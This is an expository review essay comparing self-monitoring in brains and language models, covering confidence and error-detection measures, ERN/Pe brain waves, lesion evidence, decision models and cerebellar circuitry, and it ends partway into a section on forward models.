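# Self-monitoring in brains and language models: the roles of architecture and scale

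## What self-monitoring is and how it is measured

Self-monitoring is a system's ability to detect its own errors, judge how likely it is to be right, and report its own internal states. Psychologists study most of it under the name metacognition, or cognition about one's own cognition. It also matters for large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, because people who use them to answer questions would like to know which answers are guesses.

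If a brain or a language model grows much larger but keeps the same wiring plan, whether its reports about itself become more reliable depends on what self-monitoring requires. If self-monitoring is a skill that improves with size, as vocabulary does, the reports should become more reliable. If it needs a particular circuit, such as a path that carries a finished decision back for review, then growth without that circuit would make the system more able but would not improve its reports about itself.

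The evolution of the human brain comes close to this experiment. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the same rules of cell number as other primate brains. It has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. Only its total number of neurons is remarkable. But these rules cover only the number and location of cells, so they don't show whether the wiring also changed.

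### Three abilities that can come apart

A woman dialling a plumber's number from memory presses 7 instead of 8 and stops before the next digit. This is error detection. She is only fairly sure that she has remembered the right number, and this is confidence. When asked why she chose this plumber, she says he is cheap, but she chose him because his was the first name that came to mind. Her answer is a report of an internal state, and it is wrong even though her error detection and confidence work properly.

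The plumber is a made-up example, but this kind of failure is common. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's choices between faces or between supermarket goods. The participants often missed the switch and explained why they had chosen the option they had rejected.

Error detection and confidence look similar and may share mechanisms, but Yeung and Summerfield (2012) point out in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that laboratories study them with different tasks. Work on error detection uses easy tasks under time pressure, in which people act too soon, press the wrong key and know it at once. Work on confidence uses judgements that stay hard however long people look, such as which way a cloud of flickering dots is drifting. In these tasks, people range from sure to unsure but are rarely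 certain that they have just made a mistake. Error correction is distinct from both. A correction can follow a wrong keypress within 10 to 20 milliseconds, even when people have been asked not to make corrections. People also sometimes correct errors that they never notice, so a system's ability to fix its mistakes does not show that it can report them.

Reports of internal states are the hardest of the three abilities to score. Experimenters can check an error report or a confidence rating against the right answer to the task, but they have no known answer to check against when they ask "why did you choose that plumber?" A bystander who knows how people pick plumbers could also give a plausible reply. The goal is to establish privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that draws on internal states and that nobody could get from the input alone.

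### Architecture, scale and training

"Architecture" can mean anatomical architecture, which is a physical layout such as a brain region, a layered cortex or the stack of layers in a language model. It can also mean functional architecture, which is a pattern of signal paths that quite different layouts could realise. For example, a path that re-examines a decision after it is made might run between two brain regions, or through a machine that writes down an answer and then reads it back. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought it paradoxical that a mind should divide in two to observe itself. Fleming and Dolan reply that the brain is a network, in which one set of regions can process what arrives from another. This is a claim about functional architecture. They also connect this processing with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but evidence against that anatomical claim would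 not undermine the functional one.

Scale means the number of neurons in a brain or region, or the parameters, data and computation that go into a model. Training is a separate possible explanation for differences in self-monitoring. Two models with the same architecture and size can differ in whether they were rewarded for admitting ignorance, and people can differ in a similar way.

The usual counts of scale for brains and models measure different things. A model's parameters are its adjustable weights and biases, as defined in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Most of them set the strength of a connection, so a parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) counts units and connections separately for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The largest version has 694,400 units and about 1.56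 billion connections, which is about eight times as many units and more than twelve times as many connections as the smallest version. The paper notes that counting units is "not an exact science" when a model uses the same weights in many places.

Neurons are also awkward units of scale. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the input and output of one realistic model of a cortical neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that human cortical neurons are harder to imitate in this way than the corresponding rat neurons. A total count also leaves out where the neurons are. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel,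 Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in an African elephant, but 97.5% of those were in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement. Comparisons of scale therefore make most sense between small and large models of the same design, or between the same brain region in related animals.

Self-monitoring can "depend on" a feature, such as a circuit or scale, in three senses. The feature is necessary if no system can monitor itself without it, and a single counterexample refutes this. It is sufficient if every system that has it can monitor itself, and a single system that has it but can't monitor itself refutes this. It is merely helpful if more of it makes self-reports better on average. Claims about brain regions are usually about necessity, while scale is most plausibly helpful, so evidence that size helps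 is compatible with evidence that a circuit is necessary.

### Measuring confidence

Every measure of confidence begins with first-order performance, which is how well the system does the task itself. In signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer separates signal from noise, this performance is measured by d′ ("d-prime"). For example, suppose a faint tone sounds on half the trials of a task. On each trial, the observer receives a noisy quantity of evidence and answers yes if it passes some threshold. The evidence forms one bell curve across trials with a tone and another across silent trials, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

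To compute it, take the hit rate (how often the observer says yes to a real tone) and the false-alarm rate (how often the observer says yes to silence). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

An observer who is right 75% of the time, with no bias towards yes or no, has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. The corresponding z-scores are 0.674 and −0.674, so d′, their difference, is about 1.35. Pure guessing gives a d′ of 0. Unlike percentage correct, d′ does not change when the observer only becomes more willing to say yes.

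Suppose the observer gives 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones over 400 trials, and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". The observer is sure about 240 of the right answers (80%) and 69 of the wrong ones (69%). The gap between these two rates reflects metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from errors. Metacognitive bias is the general readiness to say "sure". Two observers with different biases can be equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes sensitivity with bias.

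Sensitivity has a more serious drawback for any question about scale, because it rises when the task gets easier. Someone who guesses on every trial is right half the time by luck, and their confidence can't separate the right guesses from the wrong ones because nothing inside distinguishes them. Stronger evidence makes decisions more accurate and also makes it easier to judge whether they are correct. A larger system that does the task better would therefore look better at monitoring itself, even if its monitoring had not changed.

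Meta-d′ is the standard solution to this problem. Given a d′ and a threshold, the theory predicts how well a perfect self-rater, one who loses none of the evidence when rating confidence, could tell right answers from wrong. With a d′ of 1.35, a perfect self-rater who was sure of 80% of the right answers would still be sure of roughly 55% of the wrong ones. The observer above did worse, being sure of 69% of the wrong ones. The observer's meta-d′ is the d′ a perfect self-rater would need to produce the same ratings, which is about 0.67. A perfect self-rater with that d′ would get only 63% of the answers right.

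Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. Here it is 0.67/1.35, or about 0.5, which means that about half of the evidence available for the decision was lost by the time of the confidence judgement. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* notes that values above 1 are possible, for instance when people must answer in a hurry and can keep thinking before they rate their confidence. The ratio does not identify the cause of a loss, because noisier evidence and an inconsistent standard for what counts as "sure" both lower it.

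Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. As the task became easier, all the uncorrected measures rose steeply, by between 1.3 and 3 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest. The efficiency ratio fell by only about 0.2, so it slightly overcorrects. However, it gave inconsistent scores when 70 people took the same test on different days. Agreement between their scores was 0.42 with 400 trials a day and 0.16 with 50, and researchers commonly regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Sadnicka, Strudwick and colleagues (2025), in *Going 'meta'*, a review of metacognition in a neurological disorder, call the ratio's reliability "reasonable". Rahnev's direct measurements justify more caution, at least when a study compares individuals or small groups. A common safeguard is to adjust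 the difficulty for each participant until everyone gets the same share right before comparing confidence.

### Calibration is something else

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If it rains on 60% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is easy to understand and compute, but it can be a badly misleading measure of self-monitoring.

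A system that answers 75% of questions correctly and says it is "75% sure" of every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its metacognitive sensitivity is zero because it is equally confident when right and when wrong, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Fleming and Lau describe the reverse case, a quiz contestant who gets 60% of her answers right and says she is 90% sure after each correct answer and 80% sure after each error. She is far too confident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could identify all her mistakes.

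The Brier score, a popular summary measure, ranks this pair the wrong way round. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so lower is better. The contestant scores 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)², which is 0.262. If she had said "60%" every time, she would have scored better, at 0.24, even though her confidence would not have distinguished her right answers from her wrong ones. The score equals the unavoidable variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is how well the different confidence levels separate right answers from wrong. The contestant gets the largest possible credit, 0.24, but her calibration penalty is larger, at 0.262.

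Her problem is easy to fix, because a listener can read "90%" as "certainly right" and "80%" as "certainly wrong". Relabelling can't help the system that always reports 75%, because its reports are the same whether it is right or wrong. Better calibration may therefore mean only that a system has learned to word its confidence better, so better sensitivity at equal first-order performance is much stronger evidence of better monitoring.

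### Two brain waves that follow an error

Error detection has its own measures, recorded with electrodes on the scalp. Experimenters align the recordings to each keypress, average those for errors and correct responses separately, and compare the two averages. In the usual task, people classify the middle letter of a string such as SHS and ignore its neighbours. Under some time pressure, they get more than a fifth of the strings wrong when the neighbours conflict with the middle letter.

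Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response, a negative wave called the error-related negativity (ERN) appears over the front and centre of the scalp. Yeung and Summerfield trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A positive wave called the error positivity (Pe) follows further back on the head and peaks after 200 to 400 milliseconds. Its sources are less certain.

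The two waves reflect different processes. In one task that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people had to look away from a target that drew their eyes. They corrected all their errors but noticed only half of them. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed an error, while the Pe was clear only when they did. This evidence suggests that the ERN is linked to fast, automatic correction and the Pe to awareness of the error.

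Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, found the reverse pattern, a Pe without a detectable ERN. Their participants also classified a middle letter, and the letters around it always called for a different key. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants could not know the right answer on those trials, but they knew that a response matching the surrounding letters was wrong. Of 33 participants, 21 were good at spotting such errors and reported 82% of them. Those errors produced a clear Pe. In the time window of the ERN, the signal for those errors differed from the signal for correct responses by 0.08 microvolts, which was not statistically significant.

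The result has two weaknesses. The analysis excluded twelve participants because they detected too few errors, and comparison with a different set of correct trials did show a small negative difference, which Dumsky and colleagues attributed to the choice of baseline. Still, together with the eye-movement result, it is evidence against using the ERN to measure error awareness, since a patient with a weak ERN may be fully aware of his mistakes.

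### From brain damage to a claim of necessity

Both waves are correlates, and a region can be active during error detection without contributing to it. To show that a region contributes, researchers look for a dissociation, in which damage to the region impairs one function and spares another. Bell and Bultitude (2018) explain in *Methods matter* that the case is stronger when damage elsewhere produces the opposite pattern. For self-monitoring, the evidence would be a group of patients who do the task as well as healthy people but judge their own answers less accurately. If they also do the task worse, that alone may explain their poorer judgement.

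If damage to a region reliably abolishes an ability, the damage is sufficient for the loss, and the intact region is necessary for the ability in those brains. This does not show that the region can produce the ability alone. As *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out, it also does not show that only this damage causes the loss. Nor does the conclusion carry over to systems that are built differently. An electric car, for example, runs without the fuel line that a petrol car needs.

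Real lesions rarely provide clear support for even the modest version. Strokes follow the blood vessels, not the borders between regions, so a typical lesion includes both damage that causes the symptom and damage that does not. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, argue that nobody can tell the two apart in one patient or in a small group. A larger group does not help either if two regions are always damaged together, according to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*. An unreliable measure also does the most harm in small groups. If a dozen patients show the same metacognitive efficiency as a dozen controls, noise could still be masking a real deficit.

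Compensation also makes evidence from brain injuries harder to interpret. Patients often reach the laboratory weeks or years after the injury, when other circuits may have taken over, and some people may have relied on different circuits all along. An ability that survives is therefore weak evidence that the damaged region never contributed to it. Bell and Bultitude describe zebra finches that sang badly after researchers destroyed one song region but recovered within a day or two. The early loss was also misleading, because it came from disruption to a second region downstream, which soon returned to its normal activity.

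A lesion can also damage fibres that pass through or beneath a region on their way elsewhere. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, had been removed by suction were poor at relearning which of two objects brought a reward. For years, this suggested that the cortex itself did the relearning. When researchers instead injected a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares passing fibres, the monkeys relearned normally. A small suction cut aimed at the fibres brought the deficit back. *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage* has since shown that such surgery deprives the anterior cingulate cortex, the probable source of the ERN, of some of its incoming fibres, so a lesion can disturb an error signal that arises several centimetres away.

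### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, that share the same design. Each layer first brings in relevant information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token's list separately. The layer adds its result to the existing numbers instead of replacing them. This running total is called the residual stream, and it lets later layers use what earlier layers added. The numbers computed while the model processes a text are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed after training.

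After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Within a single run, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones. The brain has many recurrent connections, through which later stages feed back into earlier ones. In a standard transformer, a late layer can influence an early one only through the text the model has already generated.

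Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant using example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring. It can change a model's stated certainty without adding layers or parameters. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore provides evidence about scale only if both went through the same post-training.

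## What a system needs in order to compute confidence and detect errors

Models of decision-making show which signals a system needs to judge its own answers, whatever the system is made of. These models fall into three families, based on where confidence comes from. In first-order models, it comes from the same evidence that drove the choice. In post-decisional models, it also draws on evidence that arrives after the choice. In second-order models, it comes from a partly separate signal used to evaluate the choice. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) puts all three into one mathematical framework, so we can see what each architecture can and can't do.

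### Confidence from the evidence behind the choice

Suppose a cloud of dots drifts right or left with equal probability. An observer receives one number, x, as evidence of the direction. On average, x is +μ when the dots drift right and −μ when they drift left, with random noise of variance 1. The observer answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" if it is below.

With both directions equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the odds of right against left equal to the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at x. Those heights are proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2) and exp(−(x + μ)²/2). Dividing one by the other leaves exp(2μx), so the log-odds of "right" are 2μx. If x is negative, the observer answers "left", and the log-odds of that answer are −2μx, which is again a positive number. In both cases,

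P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2μ|x|)).

Since |x| is never negative, this probability never falls below 0.5. With μ = 1 and x = 0.3, it is 0.65. The observer can be very unsure, but can't conclude that the other answer was better, because evidence for the other answer would have changed the choice.

The floor is lower when there are more than two options. With ten options, the best may have only a 30% chance of being right, so the observer can say that the answer is probably wrong but can't name a better one. The floor also holds only if the response always follows the evidence. The woman who pressed 7 instead of 8 remembered the right digit, but her finger slipped. Similarly, if μ = 1 and x = 2 but the observer's hand presses "left", that response has a 2% chance of being correct, given the evidence the observer already has. To catch the slip, the observer needs only a record of which key the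 hand pressed. A program that draws its output at random from a list of probabilities can make the same kind of slip.

Lower confidence on wrong answers is not enough to show that a system can detect its own errors. In many experiments, confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong. All three families of model produced the fall in Fleming and Daw's simulations, including first-order models, which don't detect errors. In a first-order model, a strong rightward drift rarely gives a negative x, and when it does, x is usually only just below zero. Errors on easy trials therefore come with weak evidence, which produces low confidence.

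A first-order model also needs more than a running total of evidence to compute confidence. In many models of decision-making, evidence accumulates until the total reaches a fixed bound, which triggers the choice. Yeung and Summerfield point out that confidence read from the total at that moment would be the same for every choice. One remedy, which Fleming and Dolan describe, is to keep a separate total for each option and read confidence from the gap between the winning and losing totals.

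Fleming and Dolan object more broadly that if confidence is a direct translation of the evidence behind a choice, equal performance should bring equal confidence, and people who do a task equally well should be equally good at judging whether their answers are correct. Experiments contradict both predictions. This rules out a perfect translation, but a noisy one could still explain why some people judge their answers less well than others.

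### Evidence that arrives after the choice

The observer who answered "right" on x = 0.3 receives another independent sample, y = −1.0. Log-odds from independent samples add, so the log-odds of the original choice become 2(0.3 − 1.0) = −1.4. Confidence in that choice drops from 0.65 to 0.20, so the observer has detected an error.

With μ = 1, the observer's first answers are wrong 16% of the time. One more sample of the same quality lets the observer detect about two-thirds of those errors, but it also leads the observer to reject about 3% of the correct answers.

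Human changes of mind fit this model well. In an experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people judged the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets about 20 centimetres away. Sometimes they set off towards one target and veered to the other, more often from the wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, so people must have changed direction using evidence that had reached their eyes but had not yet influenced the decision. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt compared this process to a committee that acts on the first few votes and discovers its mistake as the rest come in. In his experiments, people noticed fewer errors when the stimulus was very brief or when another followed soon after the response, which supports the comparison.

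*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) estimated how long evidence keeps accumulating after a choice. Models that let it continue after the choice fitted 13 of 15 patients better than models that stopped it there. On average, the best fit came from reading confidence 0.3 seconds after the choice, and patients with later readings were also better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The sample is small, but the result matches the two-sample calculation.

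The error positivity (Pe), the later of the two brain waves that follow an error, may be a trace of this process. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* (2015), people pressed a button whenever they noticed they had made a mistake. A signal at the back of the head built up before each press, more steeply before quick reports than before slow ones, much as evidence builds up before an ordinary decision. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy argue in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* (2021) that the Pe is the accumulation itself.

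Late evidence is useless for detecting errors unless the system also keeps a record of its choice. In the worked example, the two samples add up to −0.7, which means that the dots were probably drifting left. This is evidence of an error only because the observer answered "right". The record appears explicitly in the formula that *dynConfiR*, a 2026 article about a software package for fitting such models, gives for one widely used version:

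confidence = R × (X(T + τ) − az).

Here X(T + τ) is the accumulated evidence at a time τ after the decision, az is the value where accumulation started, and R is +1 or −1 depending on the choice. Without R, the same late evidence would produce the same confidence whichever answer the person gave.

Desender and colleagues describe an alternative in which a new process starts after the choice and accumulates evidence about whether the choice was correct. In their simulations, it detected errors just as well. It could also use clues that carry no information about the stimulus, such as how long the decision took, but it still needs the record of the choice to sort evidence into "consistent" and "inconsistent".

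A system with late evidence and a record may still fail to report an error. People sometimes correct errors without noticing them, so Yeung and Summerfield conclude that awareness of an error must require a further step beyond correcting it. Part of that step is setting a threshold. In one experiment they describe, people judged brightness under time pressure and then said whether they had made a mistake. The payments encouraged them to report errors either liberally or cautiously. Their reports fitted a single scale from "surely right" to "surely wrong", with a cut-off for reporting an error that moved with the payments.

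### A second signal that evaluates the choice

Unlike the post-decisional observer, which still has the original signal, x, a second-order monitor must use its own signal, s, and a record of the action to infer what the decision process was responding to. Fleming and Daw compare this to rating another person's answer after seeing the same display.

Suppose the monitor's signal is −1.0, its noise is independent of the noise in x, and the choice was "right". From the signal alone, the odds of rightward drift are exp(−2), or about 0.14 to 1. But the decision process is right 84% of the time, so a choice of "right" is 5.3 times as likely if the dots drift right as if they drift left. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.72 to 1, or a confidence of 0.42. The monitor therefore rates the choice as probably wrong, but less firmly than the post-decisional observer, whose confidence was 0.20,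 because the monitor has no access to x, which was only 0.3.

In general, confidence is P(choice correct | confidence signal, action taken). To compute it, the monitor finds the probability of each possible direction, d, given its signal and the action a:

P(d | s, a) ∝ P(d | s) × P(a | s, d).

The last term is the probability that the decision process would have taken this action if the true direction were d (+1 for right, −1 for left). Because x is hidden, the monitor averages over all the values x might have had. If the two signals are equally noisy and have a correlation of ρ, x is normally distributed for a given d and s, with mean dμ + ρ(s − dμ) and variance 1 − ρ².

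The correlation matters because shared noise misleads both signals at once. If a chance flicker in the display makes leftward dots look rightward, the decision process and the monitor will both be wrong, and they will agree. Noise that arises separately in each pathway is what gives the monitor a chance to disagree. With μ = 1 and equally noisy signals, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the signals | Confidence when the monitor's own signal is neutral (s = 0) | Share of errors detected |
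|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% |

At a correlation of 1, the monitor has no information that the decision process lacked, and the model becomes first-order. The middle column shows how much the action contributes. When the monitor's own signal is uninformative and the two signals are independent, the monitor's confidence equals the decision process's usual accuracy. As the correlation rises, the action gives the monitor less new information.

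A closer link does not make monitoring worse in every model. Fleming and Daw discuss a model of memory in which one sample of evidence drives recall, another drives confidence, and the person compares the second sample with fixed cut-offs. In that model, a higher correlation between the samples improves metacognitive sensitivity because confidence follows more closely what drove the answer. Which model is right matters for any attempt to improve self-monitoring, and Fleming and Daw suggest experiments to decide between them.

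If the monitor's signal is less noisy than the decision signal, the second-order model can produce a meta-d′ above d′, meaning that the system distinguishes its correct answers from its errors better than its task performance would predict. The model also explains some failures of calibration, because the monitor's calculation depends on assumptions about how reliable each signal is, and those assumptions can be wrong. When Fleming and Daw kept the signals and decisions the same and varied only the assumptions, the model produced both overconfidence and underconfidence.

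Second-order models make the distinctive prediction that people should judge an answer better after giving it than before, because the action is itself evidence. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment in which people rated their confidence that a word was the solution either before or after deciding. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when they decided first. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports higher metacognitive efficiency in two experiments when information about the action was available. However, people usually give their ratings later when they choose first, so extra evidence could explain some of the gain.

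Brain stimulation avoids much of this problem. In an earlier experiment, Fleming and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. People became less confident in their correct answers when the pulse favoured a different action from the one they took, and more confident when it favoured the same action, but their accuracy did not change. This is good evidence that signals about an action can influence confidence, although it doesn't show that people carry out the full second-order calculation.

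### Conflict and mismatch

Researchers have developed separate models for the error-related negativity (ERN), the earlier of the two brain waves. According to the mismatch account, the brain keeps a copy of the command it sent to the muscles and compares it with the response that further processing of the stimulus shows to be correct. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017) objects that a similar wave appears after correct responses, when there should be no mismatch.

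In the conflict account, a system detects errors from the conflict between competing responses, without comparing its response with the correct one. Units for "left" and "right" inhibit each other, and conflict is the product of their activations multiplied by the strength of the inhibition. If that strength is 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a conflict of 0.09. After a hasty error, the wrong response may still be at 0.7 when continued processing raises the correct one to 0.6, and conflict rises to 0.42. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (2022) points out that such a system needs no structure that "knows" an error has occurred.

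However, a difficult choice can also produce conflict. In simulations, conflict peaks after the response on errors and before it on correct trials, so a system can use conflict to detect errors only if it also registers when it responded. The small wave on correct trials does not fit the theory well, because it comes after the response, when conflict should already be fading.

On one reading, the conflict theory predicts a larger ERN when the right and wrong movements are similar, whereas the mismatch account predicts a larger ERN when they differ. *Flanker task parameters are related to the strength of association* (2024), an analysis of studies of the ERN and anxiety, leaves the dispute open and suggests that both processes may contribute.

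Part of the ERN may reflect the brain cancelling a wrong movement rather than detecting an error, as Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*. They measured how long 30 people held down each key in a fast letter task. People released wrong keys sooner than right ones, and the size and timing of the ERN varied with how long they held the key.

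Neither account easily explains the Pe. In *Right but Still Lousy*, Löschner and Steinhauser (2025) used a task with several stages, in which an earlier mistake could spoil the outcome even if the last response was correct. When this happened, a Pe followed the correct response. Comparing the intended keypress with the actual one would have revealed no error, so the Pe seems to depend on an inference about the overall outcome. Fleming and Daw's model includes such an inference. Like the conflict account, it starts from a disagreement between two streams of evidence, but it converts the disagreement into a probability of error.

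### Networks without a monitoring module

Ordinary artificial neural networks can learn to produce confidence without a separate part that checks their answers. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained image-recognition networks with two outputs, one that classified the image and one that estimated the probability that the classification was correct. During training, the target for the second output was 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. Both outputs read from the same final layer of the network. The version for handwritten digits had only about 11,000 units below its outputs.

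These networks reproduced a well-known human bias. People become more confident when an experimenter strengthens both the signal and the noise in an image so that accuracy stays the same. Webb and colleagues traced the bias in their networks to training. The difference in confidence grew from 0.05 to 0.27 when only contrast varied between training images, and the bias reversed when only noise varied. Some researchers had taken the human bias to mean that people use one rule for choosing and another, cruder rule for confidence.

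The networks also used something very close to the first-order formula. In networks that chose between two digits, two dimensions explained more than 97% of the variation in the final shared layer. One dimension matched the choice, and the other matched confidence and was roughly the absolute value of the first. A gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a separate monitoring signal, since a network with a single signal can produce the same gap.

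In *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence* (2020), a network that settles into one of a few stable states reproduced the relations between accuracy, response time and confidence for each participant, as well as people's tendency to respond faster after a confident choice, with no feedback about the previous decision. The model in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (2021) does separate choice from confidence, but within a single circuit. Units that are strongly inhibited by competing units determine the choice, while less inhibited units determine confidence.

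Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, tested seven possible rules for computing confidence against the ratings of 60 people who identified noisy handwritten digits. They used a network that processes an image repeatedly, with random variation each time, until the evidence for one digit reaches a threshold. The rule that best matched the ratings based confidence on the difference in evidence between the two leading digits at the moment of choice. However, it wrongly predicted that telling people to favour accuracy over speed would raise their average confidence from 3.16 to 3.58 out of 4. Their actual average barely changed, from 3.31 to 3.33. The researchers suspect that their complicated task weakened the instruction's effect, since earlier experiments did find a rise.

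The rule itself causes a more basic failure, which is that the model never rates another answer above its own. The leading digit always has at least as much evidence as the runner-up at the moment of choice, so the gap is never negative. The networks of Webb and colleagues have the same limitation because they process the image once and receive no evidence after the choice. Their confidence can be low, but they do not reproduce changes of mind.

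The networks also failed to reproduce an important effect of brain damage. In people and animals, damaging or inactivating certain brain regions can impair confidence while leaving choices intact. When Webb and colleagues simulated damage to the final shared layer, the damage did not selectively impair confidence, because the units for choice and confidence were mixed together. They suggest that their networks lacked both a pressure for similar units to cluster and the feedback connections found in the brain.

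Damage at the other end of the network did have a selective effect. When Webb and colleagues reduced activity in the first layer to 1% of its normal level, the networks still classified images well, but their confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. This resembles blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see. A weakened input can thus remove metacognitive sensitivity but leave performance intact, without any damage to a monitor.

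### The requirements that follow

To report graded confidence, a system needs to preserve how strong its evidence was and have some way, perhaps learned, of turning that strength into a report. To conclude that a different answer would have been better, it also needs a record of what it did and, unless the error was a slip, information that did not determine the choice. That information must have either arrived later or come through a path with partly independent noise. The system must then weigh it against the record according to how reliable each source is.

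None of these requirements specifies a location. Fleming and Daw's equations work equally well whether the second signal comes from a parallel pathway, a noisy copy of the first, or the same cells a moment later. A dedicated region could still be useful, because people can learn to answer sounds with eye movements and pictures with hand movements, so the brain may need to combine evidence from any sense with a record of any action. Fleming and Daw suggest the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, as one place where this could happen.

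The system does not need to be large either. The worked example needed one extra number and a record of the choice. Making a first-order system larger may raise μ, which increases its accuracy and average confidence, but with two options its confidence still never falls below 0.5. If a system already has a second signal, greater size can help by making that signal less noisy. But if the larger system's two signals also share more of their errors, the correlation between them rises and the monitor may detect fewer mistakes.

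## What cerebellar damage does to error monitoring

The models of decision-making don't show how much size alone contributes to self-monitoring in a real brain. The cerebellum is a good place to look because it contains most of the brain's neurons. It sits at the back of the skull, beneath the cerebral hemispheres, and makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. Azevedo and colleagues counted 69 billion neurons there in 2009, out of 86 billion in the whole brain, according to the database BioNumbers. If self-monitoring depended only on the number of neurons, serious damage to the cerebellum should ruin it.

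The count of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less exact than it looks. The researchers turned brain tissue into an even suspension, stained a protein that marks most neurons and counted the stained nuclei. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the total comes from four men's brains, which is only enough to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains found an average of 67 billion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the original figure. Whichever total is right, the cerebellum contains a clear majority of the neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) lists several older estimates, and the highest for the cerebral cortex (26 billion) is far below the lowest for the cerebellum (70 billion).

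### One small circuit, repeated

The cerebellar cortex has almost the same three-layered circuit everywhere. Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues (2024) describe this circuit in *The Role of the Human Cerebellum*, a review of learning from feedback. Mossy fibres carry signals, including some from the cerebral cortex, to granule cells, which are tiny and make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons. Each granule cell sends a thin fibre towards the surface, where it splits and runs sideways as a parallel fibre. Parallel fibres pass through the flat, branching dendrites of the Purkinje cells, each of which combines well over 100,000 of these inputs. Purkinje cells provide the only output from the cerebellar cortex. They inhibit cells in the deep cerebellar nuclei, and those cells excite other parts of the brain, including the cerebral cortex by way of the thalamus.

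Each Purkinje cell also receives input from a single climbing fibre, which comes from a cluster of brainstem cells called the inferior olive. In the classic theory of the cerebellum, the climbing fibre carries an error signal. When it fires, it weakens the parallel-fibre connections that were active at about the same time, so the Purkinje cell responds differently when the same pattern of input returns. Recordings in rodents have since shown that climbing fibres also respond to rewards, so "error signal" may be too narrow a name.

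The cerebellar circuit has very few long-range links. Distant areas of the cerebral cortex exchange signals over long fibres, but Purkinje cells send no such fibres to distant parts of the cerebellar cortex, and parallel fibres reach only a few millimetres. A patch of cerebellum typically receives signals from one part of the cerebral cortex and sends its results back to the same part. The cerebellum therefore works more like many small networks side by side than one large network, with each small network forming a loop with a structure outside the cerebellum.

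### How a forward model registers a mistake

Many researchers think these small networks learn forward models. A forward model takes a copy of a command to the muscles and predicts its effects before sensory feedback arrives.

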